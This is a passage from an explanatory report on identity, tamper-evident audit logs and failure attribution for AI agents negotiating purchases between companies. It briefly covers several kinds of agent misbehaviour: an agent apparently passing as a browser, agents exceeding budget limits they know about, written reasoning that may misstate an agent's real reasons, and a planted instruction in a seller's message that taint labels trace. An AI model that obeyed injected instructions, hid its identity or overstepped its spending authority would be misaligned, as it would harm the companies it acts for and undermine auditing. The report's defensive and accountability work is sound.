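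For now, NIST advises companies to use the identity standards they already have, including OAuth and SPIFFE, with short-lived and narrowly scoped tokens. This is sensible for a company's own agents but helps less with a counterparty's, because two companies can both follow the advice and still have no agreed way to recognise each other's tokens or tell each other when one has been withdrawn.

National Law Review predicts that NIST's voluntary guidance will become obligatory in practice as regulators and courts start to refer to it, and says the same happened with NIST's earlier framework for AI risk. It expected guidance for particular industries to start appearing by the end of 2026. That timing looks optimistic for guidance on agents' identities, because the identity project is still at the comment stage.

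### Should every agent have to identify itself?

Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 in a dispute over agents' identity. According to National Law Review's summary, Amazon alleged that Perplexity's agent violated "User-Agent" identification headers while scraping Amazon's systems. A User-Agent header is a line of text that software sends to identify itself when it requests a web page. Nothing verifies the text, so any program can identify itself as an ordinary browser.

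Signed requests would let a website confirm the identity of an agent that signs them, but would not expose an agent that passes as a person by leaving out the signature. South notes that agents which operate a browser directly are nearly impossible to distinguish from their users. A site could refuse all unsigned requests, but at present that would also shut out its human customers.

Agents also have a reason not to identify themselves, since a site that can recognise them can block them or offer them worse terms. South foresees a two-tier web in which identified agents get access and anonymous ones face restrictions. Whether an agent benefits from identifying itself will depend largely on how sites treat those that do.

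The case for a lasting identity is strong in deals between companies, because reputation depends on it and an arbitrator needs to know which company to hold to the contract. But an identifier that stays the same everywhere also lets others track a company's business. South warns that the traceability auditors want can produce detailed profiles of behaviour, and Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that their certificates and logs may reveal which organisations deal with each other and how often.

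In procurement, knowing who the buyer is is worth money. A seller that recognises a large company may quote it a higher price. A supplier that sees the same buyer asking about servers, cooling equipment and office space in one city can guess that it is planning a new site, and might tell a competitor. Companies have long used intermediaries to avoid revealing who is buying, and they could no longer do so if their agents had to name them in every request.

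The two sides of the argument apply mostly to different stages of a deal. While the agents are still negotiating, the seller needs to know that the buyer is a real company that can pay, and a marketplace could certify this under a different identifier for each seller. When the seller commits, it needs the buyer's name to deliver the goods and to pursue the buyer if payment fails. The marketplace could keep a record linking the identifiers to the name and disclose the name earlier if there was a dispute or evidence of fraud. This would give the marketplace a complete view of who buys what from whom, so companies would have to trust it more than they trust each other.

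The individual agent doesn't need a lasting public identity. The buyer could create a new agent for each purchase, with its own key, provided the buyer records who owned the agent and when it was active. South recommends removing a retired agent's identity from every connected system so nobody can misuse it. The company should revoke the agent's access but keep the record of whose agent it was, because an auditor may ask about it two years later.

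## How can two companies keep a record that neither can quietly change?

An auditor examining the server purchase two years later needs to know whether anyone has edited the records since. Companies had solved part of this problem long before they used agents.

### Signed receipts

For decades, large companies have sent each other purchase orders and invoices directly from computer to computer, a practice known as electronic data interchange (EDI). Moberg and Drummond (2005), in *MIME-Based Secure Peer-to-Peer Business Data Interchange Using HTTP, Applicability Statement 2 (AS2)*, define a standard way to do this over the web. If the buyer had sent its $13,500 counter-offer by AS2 with all the protections switched on, the exchange would have run like this:

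1. The buyer's system signs and encrypts the counter-offer and asks for a signed receipt. It keeps the message, its ID and its hash.
2. The seller's system decrypts the message, checks the signature and hashes what it received.
3. The seller's system returns a signed receipt that contains the message ID and that hash.
4. The buyer's system checks the signature on the receipt and compares the hash with the one it kept.

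If the hashes match, the buyer can show an arbitrator that the seller's system received this exact counter-offer. Moberg and Drummond call this non-repudiation of receipt. They describe it as a "legal event", not a technical message, because it depends on the sender having kept the right evidence. If the buyer deleted its copy of the counter-offer, nobody could tell which document the receipt was for.

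A receipt proves that a message arrived, but not that the recipient agreed to it. One of the standard's sample receipts warns that the recipient's software may not have fully processed or understood the message. A seller could return a receipt for the $13,500 counter-offer without accepting the offer.

AS2 is still in use, and *AS2 Specification Modernization* (Petta, 2026) proposes an update that requires stronger cryptography but leaves the receipts essentially unchanged. The 2005 standard recommended a hash function called SHA-1 and allowed an older one, MD5. For each function, researchers have since produced different files with the same hash. A dishonest sender could in principle prepare two versions of an order with the same hash and use one receipt for either. Companies that keep evidence for many years should therefore hash and timestamp it again with a newer function before the old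 one becomes unsafe.

Agents could use the same four steps to get the signed messages that A2A lacks. But AS2 relies on certificates that the companies exchanged when they set up their trading relationship. Each receipt also covers only one message, so if the seller handed over only ten of the eleven messages in a negotiation, their receipts would not show that one was missing.

### Linking the entries in a log

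A hash chain makes missing and altered entries easier to detect, because each entry contains the hash of the one before it. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes a log format for AI agents that uses this method. The formula, slightly simplified, is:

previous hash stored in entry *n* = SHA-256(entry *n* − 1)

SHA-256 is a widely used hash function. Sharif's format converts each entry to a standard form before hashing it, as A2A does with agent cards before signing them.

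The table shows four entries from the seller's log of the server purchase. Suppose the seller later changes the price in entry 3 from $14,500 to $15,500.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash it stores | Check after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seller quotes $16,000 | None | Passes |
| 2 | Buyer offers $13,500 | Hash of entry 1 | Passes |
| 3 | Seller quotes $14,500 (now $15,500) | Hash of entry 2 | Passes, because entry 2 is unchanged |
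| 4 | Buyer accepts the latest quotation | Hash of the original entry 3 | Fails, because the altered entry 3 has a different hash |

The seller could repair the chain by putting the new hash in entry 4. This would change the hash of entry 4, so the seller would also have to update any later entries. Sharif estimates that standardising and hashing an entry takes about 0.1 milliseconds, so the seller could rewrite its whole log almost instantly, and every check would pass.

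A hash chain therefore protects a log from its owner only if someone else has a copy of a later hash. If the buyer had saved the hash of entry 4, the rewritten log would not match it. No later entry contains the hash of the last entry, so the seller in the table could alter the acceptance in entry 4 without breaking any link. Sharif's format ends each session with a closing entry that contains a single hash computed from all the links, and Sharif recommends storing that hash in a separate system.

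Two companies could protect each other's logs without a third party. Each agent would include the latest hash of its own log in every signed message, and the other agent would save it. If either company later changed an earlier entry, its log would no longer match the hashes the other had saved. Sharif's format does not provide for this exchange. It chains the entries of one agent's session, and each agent keeps its own log and clock.

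Sharif's format also omits the content an arbitrator would most want to read. To protect privacy, it forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log and stores their hashes instead. The log might contain a hash of the buyer's acceptance but not the words or the price. Each company would have to keep the messages in another system, and the log would help only as long as the company kept them.

### Merkle trees and transparency logs

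A simple chain is awkward for a log that many companies share, because an arbitrator checking one entry against the latest hash would need every later entry, including those from other companies' deals. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs.

If a log has four entries, its operator first hashes each one to get H1, H2, H3 and H4. It then hashes H1 and H2 together to get H12, and H3 and H4 together to get H34. Finally, it hashes H12 and H34 together to get the root, a single hash for the whole log, and signs it.

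To give an inclusion proof that entry 3 is in the log, the operator supplies only H4 and H12. The arbitrator hashes entry 3 to get H3, combines it with H4 to get H34, and combines that with H12. If the result equals the signed root, the entry is in the log. Each extra hash in the proof doubles the number of entries the log can hold, so a proof for one entry among a million takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The proof does not reveal the text of any other entry.

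A transparency log is a service built on this idea. A company submits a signed statement and gets back a receipt showing that the statement is in the log. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has a draft architecture called SCITT for such services.

In the server purchase, a shared log could settle whether the correction or the acceptance came first. If the buyer registered the new $10,000 limit and the agents registered the acceptance, the positions of the two entries would show which reached the log first, even if the companies' clocks disagreed. This order could differ from the order of the events themselves, since a correction made at 14:00 but registered at 14:10 would come after an acceptance registered at 14:05. The marketplace could therefore adopt a rule that, in a dispute, a lower limit counts only from the moment the buyer registers it.

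The operator could still cheat by showing different versions of the log to different parties. Suppose the seller has seen a version with no correction. After the dispute begins, the operator helps the buyer by showing the arbitrator a version in which the correction comes just before the acceptance. Each version has its own signed root, and the inclusion proofs work in both.

The seller can expose this if it saved the signed root it received on the day of the deal. Two different roots signed for the same number of entries prove that the operator cheated. If the arbitrator's version is longer, the operator has to supply a consistency proof, another short list of hashes showing that the longer log contains all of the shorter one in its original order. The operator can't produce this proof for a log it has rewritten. The protection fails if nobody saves and compares the roots, so companies need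 to do this routinely or have an outsider do it.

### Whoever signs first is exposed

Each company wants the other's signature on the final terms, and one of them has to sign first. Suppose the buyer's agent sends a signed acceptance of $14,500 for servers before the seller has signed anything. If the price of servers rises that afternoon, the seller can ignore the acceptance and sell to someone else. If the price falls, the seller can sign and try to hold the buyer to the deal. If the seller signs a binding quotation first, the buyer has the same choice.

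Receipts have the same weakness, because under AS2 a seller can read a message and never return the receipt. Extra rounds of acknowledgement don't help, because at some point one company has everything it needs before the other does, and it can then stop replying.

Computer scientists call this the fair-exchange problem: two parties want to swap signatures so that either both get the other's or neither does. Shimon Even and Yacov Yacobi showed in 1980 that no deterministic procedure lets two parties sign a contract fairly without a third party. Henning Pagnia and Felix Gärtner proved a more general version in *On the Impossibility of Fair Exchange without a Trusted Third Party* (1999). Two parties can reduce the advantage of getting the other's signature first by releasing their signatures a little at a time, but this takes many messages and does not remove the advantage completely.

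In the server purchase, the marketplace is the obvious third party. It could collect both signatures and release them together. To avoid handling every deal, it could instead let the companies exchange signatures directly and step in only when one fails to arrive. If the buyer then showed it the seller's signed quotation and its own signed acceptance before an agreed deadline, the marketplace would issue a confirmation that counted as the missing signature.

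A transparency log records what a company submits, but it can't make the other company sign. The companies could agree that no deal takes effect until both signatures are in the log. The company that signs second could still wait until the offer expires before deciding whether to sign, so offers should expire quickly when prices are moving.

### Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture

Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose a way to combine many of these parts. They assume that nobody should trust an agent's own account of what it did, so each participant records its own part. The user's system records instructions and approvals, the agent's side records decisions and handovers, and the outside service records the requests it received. In the server purchase, the seller's system would be the outside service, and its records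 would provide a check on the buyer's.

They define four types of record:

| Record type | What it contains | Example from the server purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Instructions, approvals, refusals and conversations between agents | The $16,000 quotation and the $13,500 counter-offer |
| Action | A request or tool call, recorded where it took effect | The order entered in the seller's system |
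| Delegation | Who passed authority to whom, with what scope and restrictions | The purchasing agent gives the hardware agent the task of negotiating |
| Authorisation transition | The old permission, the new one, what caused the change and who made it | The manager lowers the limit from $20,000 to $10,000 |

The authorisation transition record is the most valuable for the server purchase, because A2A messages and AP2 mandates have no equivalent. A complete series of these records would let an auditor work out what the agent was allowed to do at any moment. One of Kühlewind and Birkholz's examples is a procurement agent that runs for days or weeks while its permissions change.

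A shared "audit context" links the records. It extends the trace identifiers that engineers already use with details of who is acting, on whose behalf, through which chain of delegation and with what permissions. Each request carries this context in a header or inside the access token.

This works well for requests but is harder for a manager's correction. When the manager lowers a limit in the permissions system, they may not know which negotiations depend on it. The system would have to find every negotiation in progress under that limit and record the correction with each one's identifier. Otherwise, the correction would be missing from the audit trail, even though the format has a place for it.

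Two optional safeguards, attestation and a transparency log, can strengthen the records. Attestation is signed evidence about the software or hardware that produced a record, and it helps establish whether the record is authentic. A transparency log shows that the record existed when it was registered. For the correction, attestation could show that the buyer's approved permissions software was running unmodified when it wrote the record, and the log's receipt could show that the record existed before the acceptance. Attestation would not show whether the manager had entered the right number.

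Records normally go to an audit store, which Kühlewind and Birkholz want to keep separate from the agent it covers. Alternatively, each agent can have its own store and send its records to the other agent's store over the connection they already use. Kühlewind and Birkholz caution that this places more trust in the companies than an independent store would.

For two rivals, swapping signed records seems much better than each keeping only its own. Once the seller has the buyer's signed record, the buyer can't produce a different version without the seller noticing. The seller could still deny having received the record, so the buyer would also need a signed receipt. The companies wouldn't want to send records of their limits or internal discussions, but they could send hashes of those records.

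The architecture is for reconstructing events afterwards. Kühlewind and Birkholz leave enforcement during a negotiation out of its scope, so it would not have stopped the $14,500 deal.

### Comparing the proposals

The documents by Petta, Sharif, and Kühlewind and Birkholz are Internet-Drafts, which are proposals submitted to the IETF. Their authors can change or abandon them, and each version expires after six months unless it is replaced. Petta's draft revises an existing standard. Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail* and Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture are individual submissions with no formal standing in the IETF.

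Sharif gives developers more to build from, including field names, validation rules and a worked example of a payment. Kühlewind and Birkholz cover more of a deal between companies. However, they leave most of the formats for later work, and the field names in their examples are placeholders. A developer could try to write Kühlewind and Birkholz's four record types in Sharif's chained format, but someone would still have to define how one company's chain connects to the other's.

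Reid and colleagues propose that the marketplace's rules provide for the log segments that each company signs and the shared identity system that joins them. This would address a weakness of the Internet-Drafts, which sellers don't have to adopt. Reid and colleagues do not specify a format for the segments. They take the idea of a shared, tamper-evident log from AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, which discusses it only within a single organisation. They think it would also work between organisations, but give no example of anyone having tried it.

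The proposals also differ on who should sign. Sharif's basic method signs records with the agent's key. For agents with stronger identity checks, he recommends that a separate component, such as a gateway, write and sign the records. He argues that such a component has no incentive to omit or alter anything. The gateway does lack the agent's incentive, but it may belong to the same company, which has a strong incentive to omit or alter records.

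*AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026), another Internet-Draft, has the platform that operates the log sign the entries, so an agent cannot forge its own audit trail. But a company could then claim that the platform made a mistake or invented an entry, and there would be no signature from the company to disprove the claim. It seems better for the company to sign the content and the log operator to sign the receipt.

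### What the designs can't prevent

A signature shows that a company committed itself to a statement, but not that the statement is true. False entries are easiest to expose when both companies took part in the event. If the seller's log contained a $15,500 acceptance, the buyer could produce the $14,500 message and the seller's signed receipt for it. When an event happens inside one company, the other has no record of its own to check the entry against. For example, the buyer could register a lower limit that no manager had approved, and the hashes, signatures and log receipt would all be valid.

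Sharif's format has a similar weakness in how it records timing. Each entry states whether the system wrote it before, during or after the action, which matters because an entry written afterwards can't prove that a check took place first. But that statement comes from whoever wrote the entry. An outside timestamping service can support it by signing the entry's hash together with the time, which shows that the entry existed by then. If the counterparty's signed receipt for the action carries a later time, taken from a clock the arbitrator trusts, the entry came first.

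Omitted entries are harder to find. A hash chain shows when someone has removed an entry from the middle without repairing the links, but not when an entry was never written. The counterparty's copies can reveal a missing message, such as one that the seller has but the buyer's log lacks, but they don't help with internal events. Sharif requires an agent that crashes to add an entry documenting the gap when it resumes, but a dishonest company could blame a crash for entries it deliberately left out. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture can't deal with a service that refuses to record what happened.

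A company can also cheat by choosing which entries to reveal. Suppose the buyer registers only the hash of each change to its limit, to keep the amount secret. At the start of every negotiation, it could register the hash of an entry lowering the limit to $10,000. It could then reveal that entry only if it regretted the deal, and claim that the agent had exceeded its authority.

Keita and Homan address a similar problem, in which researchers run an experiment many times and report only the best result. Their recording tool registers every run, including failed and interrupted ones, so the final record includes the total number of runs. A marketplace could similarly require the buyer to show the arbitrator every sealed entry connected with a deal, and could check the number of entries against the log. The method does not capture anything done outside the recorder. Keita and Homan also warn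 that a compromised operating system can feed the recorder false data, and the resulting false record would still receive a valid signature.

A thief who steals a company's signing key can sign anything the company could. Kühlewind and Birkholz limit the damage by tying each agent's key to a credential that is normally short-lived. A transparency log also helps, because a thief who steals the key on Friday can't insert an entry into Wednesday's part of the log, so entries with receipts from before the theft stay credible. The log can't show whether a reported theft really happened, so the marketplace's rules could make each company responsible for everything signed with its key until it reports the key stolen.

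If both companies collude, they can agree on a false record and sign it together, perhaps to hide a kickback or to show an insurer an inflated price. An early entry in a transparency log would at least force them to settle on the false story at the time, since they couldn't rewrite the entry a year later. Otherwise, an investigator has to look for evidence that the companies don't control, such as bank payments or a carrier's delivery records. Kühlewind and Birkholz list collusion among all the participants as another problem they don't solve.

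### Keeping the records confidential

Many companies could have access to a shared log, so it should not contain the text of a negotiation. Kühlewind and Birkholz call for formats that let a company register only a hash and keep the content under its own control. As with AP2's checkouts, an outsider could guess the content behind a plain hash, so the company should add a long random number to the content before hashing and keep the number with the content.

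The same technique allows selective disclosure. The buyer hashes each field of a record with its own random number and signs the set of hashes. It can later reveal the price and the time of acceptance, along with their random numbers, so that the arbitrator can check them against the signed hashes while the other fields stay hidden. The arbitrator still has to see the agent's limit to test whether the agent obeyed it, but the buyer can encrypt that field so that only the arbitrator can read it.

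Even with hashes, registering an entry reveals that something happened at a particular time, as Kühlewind and Birkholz point out. The audit context that travels between companies also reveals the rough size and structure of the task and who took part earlier. If the buyer used one identifier for its talks with five server suppliers, the suppliers could compare records and discover that they were competing for the same order. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest using a different identifier for each service where nobody needs to match the records, and replacing the chain of delegation with an opaque code at the company's boundary. The buyer would keep the key to the code in its own audit store, and an arbitrator would have to get it from there.

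Privacy law can require a company to delete personal data, which conflicts with a log that nobody may change. Sharif proposes replacing the deleted entry with a "tombstone" that keeps its ID, time and original hash, so that software can still check the chain. The deletion stays visible, but a company could use privacy as an excuse to remove an awkward entry, and the tombstone would not show what the entry contained. If the log holds only hashes, each made from the text and a random number, the company can delete the text and the random number instead and leave the log intact.

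### Who would run the log and pay for it

Storage is unlikely to be the main burden. Sharif estimates that an agent writing 10,000 entries a day would need 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes a year, and compression could reduce this to a fifth or less. The estimate excludes the messages and files whose hashes the log contains. Signing adds one to two milliseconds per entry. An outside timestamp takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, which is negligible in a negotiation that lasts for days.

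The larger costs will probably be connecting each company's permissions and purchasing systems to the log, and paying someone to run it reliably for years. The drafts do not specify who should pay for this. Kühlewind and Birkholz say only that the store, the attestation service and the transparency log may need different operators, depending on how much trust the auditor requires.

The marketplace is the most practical choice to run the log, because it already has a relationship with both companies and could pay for the log out of its commission. But it may want to keep a large buyer happy, and it would decide disputes using evidence it controlled. Sharif recommends that someone other than the agent's operator keep an append-only copy, and that someone compare it with the working database hourly or daily. His suggestions include a company's own compliance team, which might satisfy the company's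 managers but not its counterparty.

Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend registering records with several transparency logs when one log might be compromised. For most purchases, a cheaper arrangement seems sufficient. The marketplace would run one log, and an industry body or audit firm would save the log's signed root every few minutes and check that each new root extended the previous one. That body or firm would not need to see any company's records, and each root would be only a few hundred bytes.

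If deals take effect only when the log issues a receipt, a failure of the log stops trading. The marketplace would need a backup and a rule for deals under way when the log failed. It would also have to arrange for someone to preserve the log and its public keys if the marketplace closed, since a company may need to prove a deal afterwards.

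## Can an investigator find out which agent or company caused a bad outcome?

Suppose the marketplace has a complete, unaltered record of the server purchase. An arbitrator can then see what happened and in what order, including that the buyer's agent accepted $14,500 after the manager had lowered the limit to $10,000. But the record doesn't show which event caused the bad outcome, because that depends on what would have happened without each one.

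### Three possible causes

Three things at the buyer may have caused the unauthorised deal: the manager's mistaken figure of $20,000, the agent checking its limit only once, and a permissions system that didn't pass the correction on to the agent. An investigator can test each one by asking whether the deal would still have gone ahead without it. The table shows the results, and also covers the maintenance problems that delayed the talks.

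| What changes | Would the agent still have exceeded its authority? | Would the buyer still have paid more than $10,000? |
|---|---|---|
| The manager enters $10,000 on the first day | Probably not | Probably not |
| The agent checks its limit again just before accepting | Probably not | Probably not |
| The permissions system withdraws the old limit as soon as the manager changes it | Probably not | Probably not |
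| There is no delay, and the deal closes before the correction | No | Probably |

The answers are only probable because agents sometimes exceed a limit they know about, as the budget experiments by Zhu, Sun and colleagues showed.

Changing any of the first three would probably have prevented the deal, so the test can't single out one of them. The delay counts as a cause only if the complaint is that the agent exceeded its authority. If the complaint is about the price, a faster negotiation wouldn't have helped.

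Researchers who study failures in groups of agents have chosen different rules for such cases, so two investigators could agree on every fact and still name different causes. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) attributes a failure to the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned it into success. The paper applies this rule only to agents' actions, but if the rule covered people too, the cause would be the manager's $20,000. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes an exception when a later component had the explicit job of catching the mistake, and attributes the failure to the step where that component missed it. Under this rule, if the buyer had instructed its agent to confirm the limit before every commitment, the cause would be the agent's acceptance.

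*Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) lets a reviewer name a primary cause and several contributing ones, from a list that includes the agent, its authority and the environment. A reviewer can also leave a case as contested when two systems' records conflict. For the server purchase, naming several causes seems better than naming only one, since the buyer has three things to fix.

All three causes are on the buyer's side, so an arbitrator deciding between the two companies may not need to rank them. Blame for the misunderstanding over the 30 June deadline is harder to assign. The buyer's system treated the date as the day of arrival, and the seller's treated it as the day of dispatch. The failure would not have happened if either system had used the other's reading, so the test gives no reason to blame one company more than the other. A causal finding also doesn't settle the legal question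 of who has to pay.

Sometimes the outcome is bad even though no agent made a mistake. Suppose the buyer gives its server agent and its network agent a shared budget of $20,000, and each spends $12,000. Each agent sees only its own spending and checks that against the budget, so both checks pass and the total reaches $24,000. *Global Coherence* (2026) proves that agents which check only their own spending cannot protect a shared budget. The buyer needs either a common ledger that checks the total whenever an agent commits money, or a separate quota for each agent. An investigator who searched the two agents' logs for a faulty step would find none, because the fault was the lack of a common ledger.

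### How well can models find the faulty step?

Finding the cause of a failure by hand is slow. Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failed attempts by 127 groups of agents to answer practical questions, many of which required searching the web. Three experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each attempt. This took them about 84 hours in total, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their annotations.

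The researchers then gave the logs to GPT-4o and tried three ways of finding the mistake. The model read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it saw a mistake, or repeatedly narrowed the search to the half it judged to contain the mistake. Reading everything at once worked best for identifying the agent that made the mistake, while reading step by step was better for finding the step where it happened. In the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, the model almost never found the right step.

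Results had improved considerably by late 2026. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes DuoTrace, a filter trained on successful runs. It selects the most unusual fifth of the steps in a failed run, and a language model then examines only those steps and their immediate neighbours. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) maps which steps used information from earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects.

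| Method on Who&When | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Best results with GPT-4o, 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5 reading the log without a filter | 44.6% | 16.3% |
| DuoTrace with its best companion method | 72.3% | 50.0% |
| DeFA with the model GLM-5.2 | 72.3% | 52.7% |

The first row is not strictly comparable with the others, because it gives equal weight to two groups of cases of different sizes.

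In one case that DeFA got right, a web-browsing agent retrieved a ranking of films, and a second agent left one film out when it compared two rankings, so the final answer was five films instead of six. DeFA traced the error to the comparison rather than to the retrieval or the final answer.

DeFA identified the wrong step in nearly half of the cases, so it could not settle a dispute by itself. Its answer was within three steps of the correct one in 71.7% of cases, which would help an investigator decide where to start reading.

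A dispute between companies would be harder to investigate than the cases in Who&When. In each of those cases, one operator ran all the agents, and the model could read every agent's messages. In the server purchase, each company can read only its own agents' internal messages.

Chen and colleagues found that even Who&When's logs contain what the agents wrote but not the instructions and information they received. In at least 21% of cases, a developer could not reliably identify the cause without these. In the researchers' own set of 220 failures, an AI investigator found the right step 30% of the time with full records and 17% of the time with only the agents' outputs. A buyer that suspects the seller's agent usually has only that agent's outputs, so the 17% figure is closer to its situation.

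### When experts disagree, or a model guesses

Some of the apparent errors in these tests may be reasonable disagreements. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently reviewed 289 logs and marked every step that contributed to the failure. They disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, two analysts blamed different steps because one expected the agents to start by searching the web and the other thought it was fine to start by writing code.

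According to In and colleagues, models look worse than they are because most benchmarks accept only one answer. When the researchers ran a model several times on the same log, it found many of the causes that different experts had named. An arbitrator could use a model this way to list possible causes, but would still have to choose between them.

High scores can mislead too. A larger benchmark, Who&When Pro, contains 12,326 failures. *ReCast* (2026) describes how the benchmark's creators inserted an error into a successful run and kept the case only if the run then failed, so that each failure has a known cause. Deng and colleagues found the right step in 80.3% of the 300 text cases they tried. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) shows that the inserted errors can be easy to recognise from their wording. In two of the benchmark's agent systems, a simple word-based classifier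 found 95% to 100% of the faulty steps. It looked at each step in isolation, so it could not have been checking whether a step contradicted an earlier one.

Natural failures contain fewer such clues. On another benchmark, AFTraj, Xu and Gao found that a similar classifier located 65.7% of inserted errors but only 20% of those the agents had made themselves. GPT-4.1 did slightly better on the natural errors than on the inserted ones. A method's score on natural failures is therefore more useful for real disputes.

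A method can also score well on a test of failure attribution by using only a step's position. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that always blaming the last step is correct for 96% of the cases in one test set. In a negotiation, the last step is usually the acceptance, and blaming it would explain very little about why the outcome was bad.

### Testing a cause by running the agent again

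An investigator can get stronger evidence by changing a suspected cause and running the agent again. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that anyone who blames an agent's behaviour on something in its history should support the claim with such a test. The investigator restores the agent to the moment before the decision, changes one thing in the history it sees, and lets it continue. They describe four kinds of change, which could work like this in the server purchase:

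- **Correct an error.** Replace the $20,000 limit in the agent's history with $10,000.
- **Change the source.** Keep a claim about the servers word for word, but label it as coming from the seller instead of the buyer's own purchasing agent.
- **Insert neutral text.** Replace part of the history with harmless text of the same length, to check that the content mattered and not just the amount of text.
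- **Add an error.** Insert an outdated limit into a negotiation that went well, and see whether the agent then overspends.

An agent may decide differently on a second run even if nothing has changed, so the investigator needs to rerun the original version as well as the changed one. If the agent accepts $14,500 in 18 of 20 runs with the old limit and in 2 of 20 with the new one, that is strong evidence that the old limit mattered. If it accepts in 18 and 17 runs, the limit made little difference, and a second check probably wouldn't have prevented the deal.

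Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use the same comparison to score models that diagnose failures. A model reads a failed run, chooses a step and proposes one replacement action. The original agent then continues from that point five times with the new action and five times with its own original action. The score is:

causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

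One study tested 13 models on 62 failures in a simulated retailer's back office, where agents handled refunds, recalls and damaged stock. The highest-scoring model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, but the differences between models were too small to rank them reliably. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

Canale and Soulis caution that fixing a failure doesn't always address its earliest cause. For example, the buyer's agent could have stayed under $10,000 by ordering fewer servers, but the quantity didn't cause the overspending.

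The buyer can't rerun the whole negotiation with something changed, because it doesn't have the seller's agent or that agent's instructions and pricing data. A rerun would also be hard to interpret because, as *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) explains, later steps may diverge for reasons unrelated to the change. The paper instead keeps all the earlier steps fixed and changes only what the model sees at one decision. The buyer could do this alone, using the messages it received, to test why its agent accepted the deal, but it couldn't find out how the seller's agent would have responded to a different offer.

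Changing an early message can also make the later messages implausible. If the investigator lowers the buyer's counter-offer from $13,500 to $9,000 but keeps the seller's reply of $14,500, the rerun tests how the agent reacts to a negotiation that might never have gone that way.

### Why a rerun may give a different answer

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different decisions. The data may also have changed since the incident, or the provider may have updated the model.

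Even software that doesn't use a language model can be difficult to replay exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated task in which fixed rules chose each action and tools sometimes failed at random. They then restored each state five times. The five copies always matched each other, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

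The saved states had left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved and restored that position, every copy matched the original. An investigator who checked only that several reruns agreed with each other would have missed the problem. So would one who checked only the final result of the task, which was the same in every run.

Exact replay may be impossible with a model that runs on a provider's computers, as it was with the one setup Pakhomov and Nijkamp tried. If so, the investigator has to run both versions many times and compare how often each decision occurs. This can show that the agent usually accepts with the old limit, but can't prove why it accepted that day.

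To come close to the original conditions, a company needs to save:

- the exact model version and its settings, including how much randomness they allow and which tools the agent could use;
- the full prompt, with the agent's instructions and every earlier message the model could see;
- the data the agent retrieved, as it was at the time, including the limit;
- the version and state of the software around the model, including its random-number position if it uses one.

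The prompt and retrieved data seem the most important. In tests by Chen and colleagues, accuracy in finding the faulty step fell from 30% to 19% when the agents' inputs were removed from the records, and from 30% to 23% when the description of the system and its setup was removed. A company can't run these tests once the provider withdraws the model, so it should run them soon after a dispute begins.

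### The agent's own explanation

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Suppose the buyer's log contains the sentence "The price is within the $20,000 limit, so I can accept." This is good evidence that the old limit was in the information the model was using, but weak evidence that the limit led to the acceptance, because the written reasoning may omit something that affected the decision or give a reason that made no difference.

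When Reid and colleagues write that an agent "plans", they mean that it produces the kind of output people would associate with planning, not that it has anything like human thought.

Written reasoning is still worth keeping because it helps investigators find errors. Xu and Gao removed it from the logs of an agent that played a text-based game. Three models had been 56% to 59% accurate at finding the faulty step, and their accuracy fell by 42 to 46 percentage points. An investigator can also use the reasoning to decide which causes to test. If the buyer's agent accepts just as often when its limit is $10,000, the reason given in the log was not the real one.

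### Tracing information to its source

Nian and colleagues point out that a log normally records what each step did but not what information it relied on. An investigator therefore has to infer where the information behind a decision came from. Taint tracing records this origin as the agents work. Software labels each piece of data with its source when it enters the system and keeps the label attached through every later step. Reid and colleagues recommend taint tracing for environments that several companies share.

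Suppose the seller's seventh message contains a planted instruction to accept before the end of the day:

1. The buyer's system labels the message "seller, message 7".
2. The buyer's hardware agent includes the instruction in a summary for the purchasing agent. The summary keeps the label.
3. The purchasing agent tells the hardware agent to accept, and the label stays with that command.
4. The hardware agent accepts. An investigator can follow the label back to the seller's message.

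Without the labels, the command in step 3 would appear to have originated with the buyer's own purchasing agent.

Labels that record which messages information came from become less useful as agents combine that information. A summary may draw on everything the agent has read, so a cautious system would give it the label of every message. After a few handovers, almost everything would carry almost every label. A system that labelled only copied text would miss an instruction that an agent had reworded. Even an accurate label shows only that a seller's message could have influenced the buyer's decision. To find out whether it did, the buyer would have to rerun the decision without that message.

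Labels may also affect what agents do. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment in which researchers presented the same false claim either as the model's own thought or as coming from elsewhere, such as a user or a tool. The rate at which models explicitly corrected the claim was 23 to 93 percentage points higher when it was presented as coming from elsewhere. If a handover removes the label from a seller's claim, the investigator has less evidence, and the next agent may also treat the claim differently.

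The buyer can label a message as the seller's, but it can't see whether the seller's agent got the instruction from one of the seller's suppliers. An investigator could trace the instruction to a supplier only if the marketplace required a common labelling system. Sellers might resist, because the labels could reveal who supplies them. Opaque codes, like those Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest for chains of delegation, would reduce that risk.

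### Finding out whose agent it was

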